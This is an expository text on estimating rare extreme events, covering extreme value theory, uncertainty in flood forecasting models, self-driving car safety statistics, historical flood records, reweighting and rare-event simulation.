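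In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) show that a method's success at detecting unfamiliar images is a poor guide to how well it identifies a model's errors. They used images that many people had labeled, about fifty people per image in one dataset, and treated the spread of answers as a stand-in for the true probabilities. This let them calculate each model's regret, the part of its expected error that a perfect model would avoid. On that dataset, they ranked fourteen methods by how well their uncertainty identified regret, and again by how well it detected unfamiliar images. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training data and 0.04 when they were very different. Random variation in training does not explain the mismatch, since the regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation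 of 0.93.

Agreement was better on a dataset of faces, at 0.64 and 0.47, so the mismatch varies with the data. The mismatch arises because the best detector of unfamiliar inputs depends only on how common each input is in the two groups, not on whether the model predicts it correctly. A flood model could flag a storm as unusual and still give no useful estimate of how far off its forecast might be.

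A more relevant test is to withhold the largest events, retrain the model and count how many of those events fall inside its intervals, as Grogan and colleagues did with whole regions. Developers may tune their methods to a test they know, so *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of alarms for learning agents, recommends testing on whole families of anomalies that the developers have not seen. It also warns that false alarms can train operators to ignore real ones.

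A modeler who can simulate many datasets from a known process, as Jiménez and colleagues did, can measure both the bias and the full variance. For real data, they suggest splitting the record into separate parts and training a model on each, though each part then contains even fewer rare events. For safety-critical uses, they advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with withheld data or expert knowledge. This advice suits ensembles better than Gaussian processes, whose intervals can also be too wide.

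With only a few withheld events, a modeler can detect intervals that are too narrow much more easily than confirm that intervals are good. Suppose a modeler tests 95% intervals on 20 independent floods. If five fall outside, the intervals are almost certainly too narrow, since correct ones would miss that many only about 0.3% of the time. If all 20 fall inside, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation used for the upper bound on a flood that had never happened.

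## Estimating events beyond the record with extreme value theory

Withholding the largest floods from training can show how well a model predicts floods of that size, but not how likely a larger flood is. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, can estimate that probability. It uses moderately extreme events to measure how quickly the tail of a distribution thins out, and assumes the same pattern continues beyond the record. Hydrologists estimate 100-year floods this way, and researchers have applied the idea to rare language-model behavior.

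### The generalized Pareto distribution

When a river's daily flow X passes a high threshold u, the excess is X − u. Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) proved that, under mild conditions, the distribution of these excesses approaches a single family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, as the threshold rises. Engelke and colleagues compare the theorem to the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent values tend towards a bell curve. The normal, exponential and Student's t distributions meet the conditions, but the Poisson distribution, a common model for counts, does not.

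Above the threshold, the chance that the flow exceeds a level x is approximately

P(X > x) ≈ P(X > u) · (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excesses, in the same units as the flow. The shape ξ determines how the tail thins out. At ξ = 0 the last factor becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ), so every further rise of a given size divides the probability by the same number. A positive shape gives a heavier tail, making very large values much more common. With a negative shape, the flow has a maximum of u + σ/|ξ|.

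To make an estimate, the modeler chooses a threshold and counts the share of days above it. The next step is to fit σ and ξ to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed excesses most probable. Solving the formula for x then gives the level that the flow exceeds with any smaller probability p:

x = u + (σ/ξ) · [(P(X > u)/p)^ξ − 1].

Suppose the threshold is 100 cubic meters per second, the flow exceeds it on 1% of days, and the scale parameter is 20. The table gives the estimated levels for three values of the shape parameter.

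| Chance of exceeding the level on a given day | Shape −0.2 | Shape 0 | Shape 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 137 | 146 | 158 |
| 0.0001 | 160 | 192 | 251 |
| 0.00001 | 175 | 238 | 398 |

The three curves give nearly the same estimate for the flow that the river exceeds once every 1,000 days, and a few decades of records are enough to check it. Their estimates for the flow exceeded once every 100,000 days, or 274 years, differ by more than a factor of two. If the town builds a wall for a flow of 238, the river overtops it about once every 274 years if the shape is 0, and about once every 21 years if the shape is 0.2. If the shape is −0.2, the river never overtops the wall, because the flow cannot exceed 200.

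A realistic record can't distinguish these shapes reliably. For maximum likelihood, the standard error of the shape is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of excesses. With 100 independent excesses and a true shape of 0, the standard error is 0.1, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, the full range of the table. Halving the standard error requires four times as many excesses. Raising the shape by one standard error increases the 274-year level from 238 to 299, while raising the scale by one standard error increases it only to 258. Fits that overestimate the shape tend to underestimate the scale, which offsets part of the error.

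### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold gives more excesses and a steadier fit, but the curve may not be accurate there because the theorem describes the limit as the threshold rises. The normal distribution illustrates this well because its excesses approach their limiting shape of 0 very slowly. Suppose a modeler has 10,000 independent values from a standard normal distribution and wants to estimate the level that one value in 100,000 exceeds. The true level is 4.26. The last column shows the estimate calculated from the limiting shape and the exact average excess, so all of its error comes from the approximation.

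| Share of values above the threshold | Number of excesses | Standard error if the shape is fitted | Estimate with shape 0 (true value 4.26) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.03 | 5.64 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.10 | 4.67 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.32 | 4.37 |

In practice the modeler would fit the shape, which would come out slightly negative and remove some of this bias, but the compromise would remain. *Radial Tail Repair* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) derives it for heavy-tailed data. One part of the paper's error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of excesses, and another shrinks as the threshold rises. The error also grows with the logarithm of the level the modeler wants to estimate.

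A generalized Pareto distribution keeps the same shape parameter when the threshold rises, so a standard check on the threshold is to fit the shape parameter at many thresholds and look for a range in which it stays roughly constant. Pasche and Engelke (2022) point out in *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression* that comparing the training loss at different thresholds would not work, because each threshold selects a different set of excesses.

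### Extreme outcomes at familiar inputs

The curve described so far gives every day the same risk, but a very high flow is much more likely after a week of heavy rain. Quantile regression uses the day's inputs to estimate the level that an outcome has a chosen probability of exceeding. For the 99% level, which the outcome has a 1% chance of exceeding, the loss function weights each unit of underprediction 99 times as heavily as a unit of overprediction. This works as long as enough observations lie above the level. In a simulation with 1,000 observations and no inputs, Pasche and Engelke found that the estimates were too low beyond the 99.9% level, because the method cannot predict a value higher than the largest observation.

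Extreme quantile regression fits a generalized Pareto tail that depends on the inputs. An ordinary model first estimates a moderately high level for each input, such as the level that the outcome exceeds 20% of the time. A second model uses the amounts by which outcomes exceed that level to estimate how σ and ξ vary with the inputs, and the generalized Pareto formula then extends the curve to higher levels. *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (Velthoen, Dombry and colleagues, 2021) builds the second model from many small decision trees. *Extremal Random Forests* (Gnecco, Terefe and Engelke, 2022) fits the tail for each new input by giving more weight to similar past cases. Both methods outperformed ordinary quantile regression in simulations.

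Pasche and Engelke tested neural networks on the Aare river in Bern. The networks predicted the tail of the distribution of the next day's flow from the previous ten days of rainfall at six stations and flow at two gauges. They trained on data from 1930 to 1958 and then made forecasts up to 2014 without retraining. The test period included the flood of August 2005, the largest since measurements began at the Bern station.

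On the evening before the river first passed its 100-year level in that flood, the model put the chance of this happening the next day at about 2.5%, which is 920 times the usual value of about 1 in 36,500. Pasche and Engelke suggest issuing a warning whenever the probability exceeds 100 times the usual value. This rule would have given a warning before all four periods in which the river passed the 100-year level. It would have given about 74 warnings over the whole test, an average of 1.3 a year, which may be acceptable if responding to a warning takes few resources.

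The official forecasts in 2005 underestimated the flood, partly because forecasters did not trust the extreme rainfall predictions, and the warnings came too late. Pasche and Engelke therefore call their method a competitive alternative to physics-based models. But they could not compare it directly with the official forecasts, because the exact forecasts are no longer available. Four floods are also too few to estimate how often the method would miss one.

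The generalized Pareto tail lets the model estimate levels above any flow in its record, but the tail's parameters, σ and ξ, come from an LSTM, which can only output values up to a limit. If the rainfall is far beyond the record, the predicted tail may barely respond to it.

### Inputs that are themselves extreme

Predicting the effect of unprecedented rain requires an assumption about how the response continues. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, assume that it becomes simple once one measures both rain and runoff by their rarity. For large values, their method replaces each value with

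x* = −ln(2p),

where p is the chance of exceeding that value. It estimates p from a generalized Pareto tail, so the scale continues beyond the record. Near the edge of the data, the method fits a straight line to the typical (median) y* for each x*, extends the line, and converts the result back to the original units.

Suppose runoff depends only on rain and always rises with it. The rainfall exceeded on one day in 100,000 must then produce the runoff exceeded equally rarely, so the line is y* = x*. Let the rain have a threshold of 50 mm, a scale of 10 and a shape of 0, and the runoff a threshold of 20 mm, a scale of 7 and a shape of 0.1, with 1% of days above each threshold. The 1-in-100,000 rain is 119 mm, and the matching runoff is 90 mm. A straight line in the original units, with the correct slope at the threshold, would give only 68 mm. The method can therefore follow a response that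 bends upward. However, it includes no physical constraints, and in this example it predicts more runoff than rain once the rain exceeds about 160 mm.

Random noise in the response can change the line. If the signal has a heavy tail and the noise has a tail no heavier than that, the slope stays at 1 and the line at most shifts downward. With lighter tails the slope can fall, for example to 0.5 when signal and noise are both normal with equal variance. Buriticá and Engelke prove that, for a wide range of models, the relative error shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The proof assumes that the noise does not have a much heavier tail than the signal and that the response behaves regularly at large inputs, for instance like a power of the input. It does not give the size of the error for a particular record, and for some distributions it covers only a limited distance beyond the threshold.

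A rival method, engression, assumes that noise is added to the input before the response function is applied, so that Y = g(X + η), where η is the noise and g always rises or always falls. For example, if a rain gauge reads 100 mm but the catchment received 110 mm, the river's response shows the effect of 110 mm. Enough variation of this kind reveals how g continues beyond the largest reading.

Buriticá and Engelke compared engression and progression with two kinds of random forest, which average many decision trees. They trained each method on 1,000 simulated cases, then used it to predict responses to inputs so large that only about one in 100,000 would exceed them. The ordinary random forest predicted a constant beyond its training data, and the version that fits local straight lines failed on quadratic and cubic curves. Engression and progression did similarly well, although engression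 made the cubic curve too shallow and progression made the quadratic one too steep.

When the effects of two inputs added up, progression had the smallest errors under every input shift the researchers tried. With five inputs, two of which interacted, progression's assumption of separate effects was wrong, and engression did best when the average of an input shifted. The ranking depends on which method's assumption matches the process that generated the data, and the researchers could check this only because they had written that process themselves.

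For classification, Engelke and colleagues describe a different assumption, that once all inputs are on a common heavy-tailed scale, the class of a very extreme case may depend only on the proportions between the inputs and not on their overall size. A classifier can then learn from the proportions in the largest recorded cases. Its probabilities stay constant as all the inputs grow by the same factor, whereas a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100%.

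### Generative models with corrected tails

Some models generate whole scenarios, such as a map of rainfall across a region, by transforming random noise. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network generates samples this way while a second learns to distinguish them from real data. The noise limits the extremes that a GAN can produce. Engelke and colleagues report that uniform noise gives outputs with a fixed maximum and that normal noise gives light tails, no matter how heavy the real data's tail is.

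One remedy is to start from heavier-tailed noise. *Pareto GAN* (2021) estimates the shape of each variable's tail from the data and builds a generator with matching tails. Another remedy is to model the sizes of extremes statistically and use the network only to learn how they occur together. *Modelling and simulating spatial extremes* (Boulaguiem, Zscheischler and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to yearly extremes of temperature and rainfall in western Europe. The method outperformed both ordinary GANs and standard statistical models of spatial extremes, but captured the links between places better for temperature than for rainfall.

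Diffusion models, which turn noise into a sample in many small steps, have a similar problem. *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (2024) replaced the normally distributed noise with noise from a Student's t distribution and reported better tails on weather data. But when Cherkaoui and colleagues trained such a model on 25,000 artificial samples with 150 variables each, its far tail was almost the same as that of a version with no trained network. The model had therefore learned little about extremes from the data, and they came from the chosen noise instead. The heavy-tailed models did learn the tail of wildfire sizes, a single variable with the same number of samples.

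Cherkaoui and colleagues instead correct an ordinary diffusion model after training. In their artificial data, such models were reasonably accurate up to about the 1-in-10,000 level and then produced too few extremes. Data are scarce beyond that level, since 25,000 samples contain only two or three such values of each variable. The correction describes each sample by its distance from zero and its direction. It fits separate tails to the distances in the real and generated data, then stretches the generated extremes to match the real tail. If the model's tail falls with the fourth power of distance and the real one with the square, a sample at three times the threshold moves to nine times the threshold.

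The correction keeps the direction the same, so it changes the overall size of a rainfall map but not its pattern. If the model has learned the wrong pattern for extreme storms, the correction does not fix it. The method improved the tails for hourly rainfall in two US regions, with 150 cities in each, but the test went only to the 1-in-1,000 level, well within the range of the training data. On wildfires, it overcorrected the far tail because wildfire sizes did not follow the assumed power law closely enough.

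### Conformal intervals for extreme levels

Ordinary conformal prediction takes its margin from the recorded errors, so it needs at least 9,999 calibration cases to give a finite 99.99% interval. Pasche and colleagues instead fit a generalized Pareto tail to the largest errors and calculate the margin from that fit. Because the fit is uncertain, they split the permitted 0.01% chance of a miss in half. They estimate the margin that 0.005% of errors exceed, then use the upper end of a 99.995% confidence interval for that margin.

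The extra caution was necessary in simulations, because using the fitted curve directly gave too many misses at the highest levels when the calibration set was small. The cautious version met its target on average in nearly every setting, but its intervals were often wider than necessary at less extreme levels. In the hardest case, the researchers used 50 excesses from 1,000 calibration cases to set an interval that should fail once in 100,000 cases. Calculating the upper limit then caused numerical problems in up to 85% of repetitions, though changing the threshold slightly often solved them.

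On the Aare, the 99.99% intervals met their target with every forecasting model. Correct intervals would average 1.4 misses over the 38 test years, so meeting the target means that each model's intervals had at most one miss. Intervals that failed twice as often as intended would still have at most one miss about 23% of the time, so the test gives only moderate support at that level. The method also lacks the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, because it relies on the tail having the assumed form.

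### When the process changes

A tail fitted to past data describes future extremes only if the process that produces them stays the same. Pasche and Engelke estimated the 100-year flood level for Bern in the usual way, using yearly peaks from 1930 to 1958. The river exceeded that level several times from 1999 onwards. Updating the estimate each year would have given little warning, because it stayed fairly stable until 1999 and became much higher only afterwards. The Swiss environment office confirms that extreme flows changed in the 1990s but has found no clear cause.

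One way to adapt is to let the tail depend on current rain and flow. The neural network forecast the 2005 flood risk from the rain and flow of the preceding ten days, although its training data ended in 1958. This can work when a change appears in the inputs, such as heavier rain, but it fails if the same rain starts to produce a larger flood, because the network has learned the old relationship.

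Modelers can also give more weight to past cases that resemble the present. Pasche and colleagues weighted calibration errors by season, from 2 for errors from the same time of year to 0 for those from the opposite time. If the excesses are spread evenly over the year, this reduces their effective number by about a third. The study left out the data after 1999, so it did not test whether weighting could cope with the break in the 1990s. Pasche and colleagues note that a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes might require other methods.

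### When the worst events have a different cause

Moderate events help predict extreme ones only if the same mechanism produces both. Suppose the river in the worked example has only ordinary storms in its record, and the curve fitted to them has a shape of 0. The curve predicts a flow above 300 about once in 6,000 years. But suppose a hurricane also reaches the catchment every 50 years on average, and half of these hurricanes push the flow above 300. The true rate is then about once a century, roughly 60 times the curve's estimate.

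A 40-year record has about a 45% chance of containing no hurricane. If it contains none, the excesses from ordinary storms would fit the curve well, and a stability plot would show nothing wrong. The theorem still holds for the combined distribution, but only above a threshold so high that hurricanes cause most of the excesses, and the record has few or no data above that threshold.

If the record identifies the cause of each flood, the modeler can fit a separate tail to each cause and add the rates. This requires enough examples of every cause. With about one hurricane in 40 years, examples of hurricane floods would have to come from other rivers or from simulation. Cherkaoui and colleagues use a partial check for data with many variables. They test candidate thresholds to find the level above which a sample's direction no longer depends on its size. The check can detect storms whose pattern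 changes with size if the record includes them, but not a mechanism that has yet to appear.

### When there are too few excesses

The number of excesses can overstate how much information a record contains, because high water usually lasts several days. In 40 years, the river in the example spends about 146 days above its threshold, but if each flood lasts three days, there are only about 49 separate events. The 95% interval for a true shape of 0 then runs from −0.28 to 0.28. With the scale held at 20, the estimate of the 274-year level could range from 161 to 523.

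Pooling records can narrow this range if several rivers have the same shape parameter. Ten independent rivers with 49 floods each would narrow it to about 203 to 290. But neighboring rivers are not independent, and a river with an unusual catchment may have a different shape parameter.

A modeler can make a similar assumption within one record by keeping the shape constant and letting only the scale vary with the inputs. The best model in Pasche and Engelke's simulations did this, and the assumption was correct in those simulations. They also suggest limiting the shape to between −0.5 and 0.7 to keep training stable, and a modeler with outside knowledge can narrow the range further with an expert prior. In the worked example, even the range from −0.2 to 0.2 includes both a wall that fails every 21 years and one that never fails, so a limit helps with the decision only if outside knowledge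 justifies a much narrower range.

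## Collecting more data on rare events

The most direct way to improve estimates of rare events is to keep observing until more of them happen, but this can take a long time. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles of driving, so a fleet of self-driving test cars could easily drive for years without a death even if it were more dangerous than human drivers.

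### The cost of waiting

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, calculated how far a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. The calculation is the rule of three with miles in place of years:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

C is the required confidence, here 95%, and R is the chance of driving one mile without a death, here 1 − 0.0000000109. The required distance is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

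That is the minimum, because it applies only if no one dies during the test. By the same logic, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars.

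Real fleets are now much larger. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 190 million driverless kilometers, or about 118 million miles, by February, according to CleanTechnica's *Apollo Go Reaches 20 Million Trips, 190 Million Fully Driverless Kilometers* (2026). Waymo added roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would pass 580 million around the end of 2027. If its true death rate were 80% below the human rate, it would have about an 87% chance of reaching that distance with no more than two deaths. But Waymo collected these miles by carrying passengers, while Kalra and Paddock asked whether test-driving could establish safety before the cars went on sale.

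Waymo's mileage is already enough to measure more common outcomes. Its cars had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. IIHS could not calculate a rate for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

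Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles would produce only about three deaths on average. Such a comparison also requires deciding which deaths to count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's crash comparisons include all collisions regardless of fault, but a test of the software's own mistakes might exclude this crash.

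The figures also combine every version of the software, because each version alone has driven too few miles. An older version's safe miles are evidence about the current one only if the changes did not introduce a new fault. A researcher writing in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that engineers should ask how much driving adds to the confidence they already had. No one would build a self-driving car without many other precautions, so the miles are never the only evidence.

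### Historical and geological records

River gauge records usually go back decades, but evidence of older floods survives. People carved high-water marks into bridges and churches, and described floods in chronicles and town accounts. In sheltered places along a river, floodwater slows and drops layers of sand and silt. Geologists date these layers, often from plant remains buried in them, and use the height of a layer and the shape of the channel to estimate the flow that left it.

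This evidence shows how often the river passed a high level, not what it did in ordinary years. Suppose it covers h years, and every flood above a level H left a trace. If F is the chance that a year passes without such a flood, the probability of finding traces from k particular years and none from the others is

Fʰ⁻ᵏ · (1 − F)ᵏ.

The modeler multiplies this by the likelihood of the gauge data and fits one curve to both. The years without a trace count too, because they show that the river stayed below H.

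A thousand years of such evidence could largely determine the shape of the tail in the earlier example, where the town considered a wall for a flow of 238 cubic meters per second. If each flood lasts three days, a shape of 0.2 implies about 16 floods above that flow in a thousand years, a shape of 0 implies about one, and a shape of −0.2 implies none. Finding exactly one flood layer at that height would rule out both −0.2 and 0.2.

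The calculation assumes that no trace is missing. But a later flood can wash away an older layer, and chroniclers may have recorded only floods that damaged something. If the river has since cut its bed deeper, the estimate of the old flow will also be wrong. A thousand years is long enough for the climate and the land to change, so the average rate over that time may differ from today's.

Old floods are much less useful for training a neural network directly, because a layer of silt contains no daily weather record. The LSTM in Ryd and Nearing's *Fine Flood Forecasts* (2025), for example, uses 365 days of weather to predict a single day's flow. The silt can still show that the highest flow a model can predict is too low.

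### Pooling regions

Pooling treats records from many places as one long record. Hydrologists commonly divide each river's yearly peak flows by that river's average yearly peak, which puts small streams and large rivers on the same scale. They then fit one curve to all the ratios and multiply it by the local average to estimate peak flows for a particular town.

A hundred rivers with 40 years of data each provide 4,000 river-years, but these are not independent. If every pair of N rivers has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

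N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent rivers. With 100 rivers and a correlation of just 0.1, this is about 9, so the 4,000 river-years are worth about 370. Adding more rivers with the same correlation could never bring the number above 10.

The method also assumes that the rescaled rivers share one distribution. Suppose half the rivers have a tail shape of −0.2, the other half have 0.2, and the pooled estimate is near 0. In the wall example, towns on the −0.2 rivers would build higher walls than they need, and the 0.2 rivers would overtop their walls about 16 times in a thousand years instead of about once.

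A neural network can relax this assumption, because it can take a description of each catchment, such as its elevation and soil moisture, and learn how the response varies. This requires descriptions that capture the differences affecting the response. Ryd and Nearing trained an LSTM on 6,375 river basins and tested it on a random sample of 159. They compared it with LSTMs trained on single basins and with fine-tuned versions of the shared model, which were trained further on one basin's data. The scores use the same scale as before, where 1 is a perfect forecast.

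| Training | Average score | Median score |
|---|---:|---:|
| One basin | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| All 6,375 basins | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| All basins, then fine-tuning on one | 0.54 | 0.63 |

So local data added information even after the model had learned from thousands of other rivers, especially where the shared model did badly. But fine-tuning made forecasts worse in 22% of cases. These scores cover flow on all days, so they don't show whether fine-tuning improves forecasts of the largest floods.

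Pooling data from several places adds no evidence about conditions that none of them have. The translocation that AI weather models appear to rely on has the same limit. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from five metropolitan areas. Human drivers' rate of serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but none of the five areas gets much snow, so the data contain almost no evidence about driving in it. According to Quartz (2026), the cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

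### Near misses and precursors

In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators mistakenly cut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Two years later, a similar sequence of events at Three Mile Island caused a partial meltdown.

Near misses like this are more common than disasters, so they provide data sooner. To estimate the risk of a disaster from them, one also needs to know how often they turn into one:

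disasters per year = near misses per year · chance that a near miss becomes a disaster.

The second factor is usually the harder one to estimate. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes how US regulators began to examine in November 2026 whether a software fix had stopped Waymo's robotaxis from driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The robotaxis had done this in Atlanta and Austin, and most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. The incidents reveal a fault before it has injured a child, but they are little help in estimating how likely an injury is. If there had been 20 incidents and no collisions, for instance, the chance of a collision each time could still be as high as 14%.

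One could estimate the second factor from a system with more data, but Waymo's figures show how misleading this can be. Among human drivers in its areas, about one injury crash in 18 is serious or fatal. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, so at the human ratio about 10 would have been serious or fatal, over three times the actual number. Here the error made the cars look more dangerous than they were. The same method would make a car look safer than it is if the car avoided minor bumps but occasionally failed to brake at high speed.

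Another approach measures how close each near miss came to disaster and uses extreme value theory to estimate the chance of an actual disaster. Suppose 1% of encounters between two cars come within one second of a collision. The modeler fits a generalized Pareto distribution to how far these gaps fall below one second, then calculates the chance that a gap reaches zero. With a scale of 0.15 seconds and a shape of 0, the estimate is about 13 crashes per million encounters. With a shape of 0.2 it is about 145, and with −0.2 it is zero, because the fitted distribution allows no gap shorter than a quarter of a second.

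This method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. A car that brakes slightly too late will have many close calls before it hits anything, but a car whose sensors cannot detect a certain kind of obstacle may hit the first one at full speed, with no near miss beforehand.

### What one more flood adds

When a record contains only one or two disasters, adding another can change a model's forecasts considerably. *Accelerating HEC-RAS* (July 2025) appears to provide a clear example in its test on the 2011 Mississippi flood. The model trained on all the data from 2002 and 2008, including the major flood of May 2008, did far better than the one trained on 80% of that data.

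But the paper describes the test in two incompatible ways. According to another passage, the successful model also trained on the first quarter of the 2011 simulation, when the flood was already rising. If that is correct, the model had seen part of the event it was supposed to predict. The same passage gives the size of the added data as 8,737 hourly values, or about a full year.

It is also unclear whether the 80% of the data used to train one model excluded the May 2008 flood. If the two-year sequence follows calendar years and the researchers held back the last 20%, the held-back part began in August 2008. Both models would then have trained on the flood, and something else would have to explain the difference between them.

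Both models also had an easier task than real forecasting, because they were given the flow entering the stretch of river and the water level at its lower end for every hour of 2011. HEC-RAS, the US Army Corps of Engineers' physics-based river model, produced these values and the "true" flood used to judge the forecasts. A better test would remove only the May 2008 flood from one training set and an equal number of ordinary days from another, as Sun and colleagues did with tropical cyclones.

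Martel, Arsenault and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the ability of LSTM-based hydrological models to simulate streamflow time series*, compared six ways to improve an LSTM's predictions of flood peaks. They used 88 catchments in Quebec and predicted the streamflow in each with a model that had not trained on that catchment. Three methods supplied new information: more weather variables, flows simulated by a conventional hydrological model, and data from many other catchments. Two changed only how the network used its data, either by repeating the peak flows in training or by adding attention, which lets a network give some parts of its input more influence than others. The sixth combined several of these methods.

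A simple LSTM simulated peak flows about as well as the conventional model, and LSTMs combined with a hydrological model did better. The improvement suggests that new information is valuable, although some of that information came from the hydrological model's equations rather than from more observations.

### Reweighting and oversampling

Reweighting multiplies the loss on rare cases, and oversampling repeats those cases during training. A flood with a weight of 100 affects the average loss as much as 100 copies of it would. Neither method adds new floods to the training data.

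Suppose a record has 10,000 days, and 10 of them are flood days. Giving each flood day a weight of 999 makes floods and ordinary days count equally. A standard formula for the effective number of cases is

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²),

where the w's are the weights. Here it gives about 40, so a weighted average over all 10,000 days is only about as precise as a plain average over 40. Each flood day also has 5% of the total weight, so one faulty gauge reading could noticeably distort the model.

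Both methods distort predicted probabilities too. After training on a sample in which half the cases are floods, a model treats floods as common. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, makes the distortion easy to correct. It models the logarithm of the odds as a sum:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ.

Here p is the probability of the event, the x's are the inputs, and β₀ is the intercept. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng give a correction to the intercept:

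corrected β₀ = fitted β₀ − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) · (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))].

τ is the true share of events, and ȳ is their share in the training sample. With a true rate of 0.1% and a half-and-half sample, the correction is ln 999, or about 6.9. It works because balancing the sample multiplies the odds by 999 for every input, which adds the same constant to every log-odds and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

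| Probability from the balanced sample | Corrected probability |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |

The same adjustment works for a neural network if its probabilities are calibrated for the balanced sample, but they probably won't be if the network has memorized ten repeated floods. The correction also assumes that the modeler chose cases only by their outcome and knows the true rate. If floods are independent, ten in 10,000 days are compatible with a rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%, so the corrected 0.9% in the table could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. King and Zeng give a separate correction for small samples, because logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events when it has few examples.

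Giving rare events more weight in training also shifts predictions of quantities. Suppose that certain weather leads to 100 mm of runoff one time in a hundred and 10 mm otherwise. The average is 10.9 mm, but a model trained on squared error with 99 times as much weight on the 100 mm cases would predict 55 mm. That prediction might be useful as a warning, but it overestimates the average runoff.

Choosing cases by outcome is most useful when measurements are expensive. For example, a hydrologist could collect soil data for all 10 flood days and only 50 of the 9,990 ordinary days. The variance of an estimate comparing the two groups would be only about 20% larger than with data for all 10,000 days. Measuring more ordinary days could at most eliminate that 20% increase, while adding 10 more flood days and 50 more ordinary days would halve the variance.

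## Simulating events that have not been observed

When a record contains too few disasters, modelers can simulate more with a physics-based model, or simulator. Its equations don't depend on past records, so it can produce hotter days and higher floods than any observed. The simulated events add information if the equations still hold under the new conditions. That is a safe assumption for the conservation of energy, but less so for the approximate formulas that represent clouds and other processes too small for the simulator's grid.

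The June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest shows how much a simulator can add. *Storylines for unprecedented heatwaves based on ensemble boosting* (Fischer, Beyerle and colleagues, 2023) fitted an extreme value distribution to the region's hottest five days in each year from 1950 to 2020. The distribution had an upper limit of 33.6°C for the average daily maximum over five days. The heatwave exceeded that limit, so by this estimate it was impossible. Adjusting the distribution for global warming still gave a probability of zero or nearly zero.

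In 930 years of weather simulated by the climate model CESM2, only one heatwave was as far above the seasonal normal as the real one, and none quite matched it after a correction for the model's slightly exaggerated year-to-year variation. But when the researchers restarted the model shortly before five of its worst heatwaves, it produced some that exceeded the real event even after this correction.

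### Worst cases and probabilities

Simulated disasters can be used to train a model or test the design of a levee. They can also be used to estimate how often such disasters happen, but only if the modeler knows how likely each simulated event is.

Hakim and Agrawal simulated an extreme hurricane without estimating its probability. They looked for small changes to the weather of September 22, 2022 that would send Hurricane Fiona towards the US East Coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They used a weather model that can calculate how each change in the starting weather affects the air pressure at a chosen place two days later. After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, the model produced a storm near the mid-Atlantic coast with a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy.

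With random changes to the starting temperatures instead, none of 1,000 runs came close to this storm. The storm also merged with a trough of air about as cold as the coldest that weather balloons had measured over Virginia at that time of year. Both results suggest that the storm is very unlikely, but neither gives its probability. A model trained on many such storms could learn what they look like but not how often to expect them.

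### Plain simulation

The simplest way to estimate a probability is to run the simulator many times and count. If an event has probability p in each run, the relative error of the estimate from N independent runs is

√((1 − p)/(pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN).

To estimate an event's probability with a relative error of 10%, a modeler needs enough runs to see the event about 100 times. If the probability is 0.00001 per run, that takes ten million runs. *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times* (Finkel and O'Gorman, 2025) gives the example of a once-a-century storm, which takes 10,000 simulated years to measure this precisely. Most of that computing time is spent simulating the years between storms.

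Rare-event sampling uses more of the computing time to simulate the event and then corrects the probabilities. Its two main forms are importance sampling and splitting.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the modeler draws the simulator's random inputs from a distribution Q that makes the event common, instead of from their real distribution P. Each run x then gets a weight

w(x) = P(x)/Q(x),

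and the estimated probability is the sum of the weights of the runs that produced the event, divided by the total number of runs.

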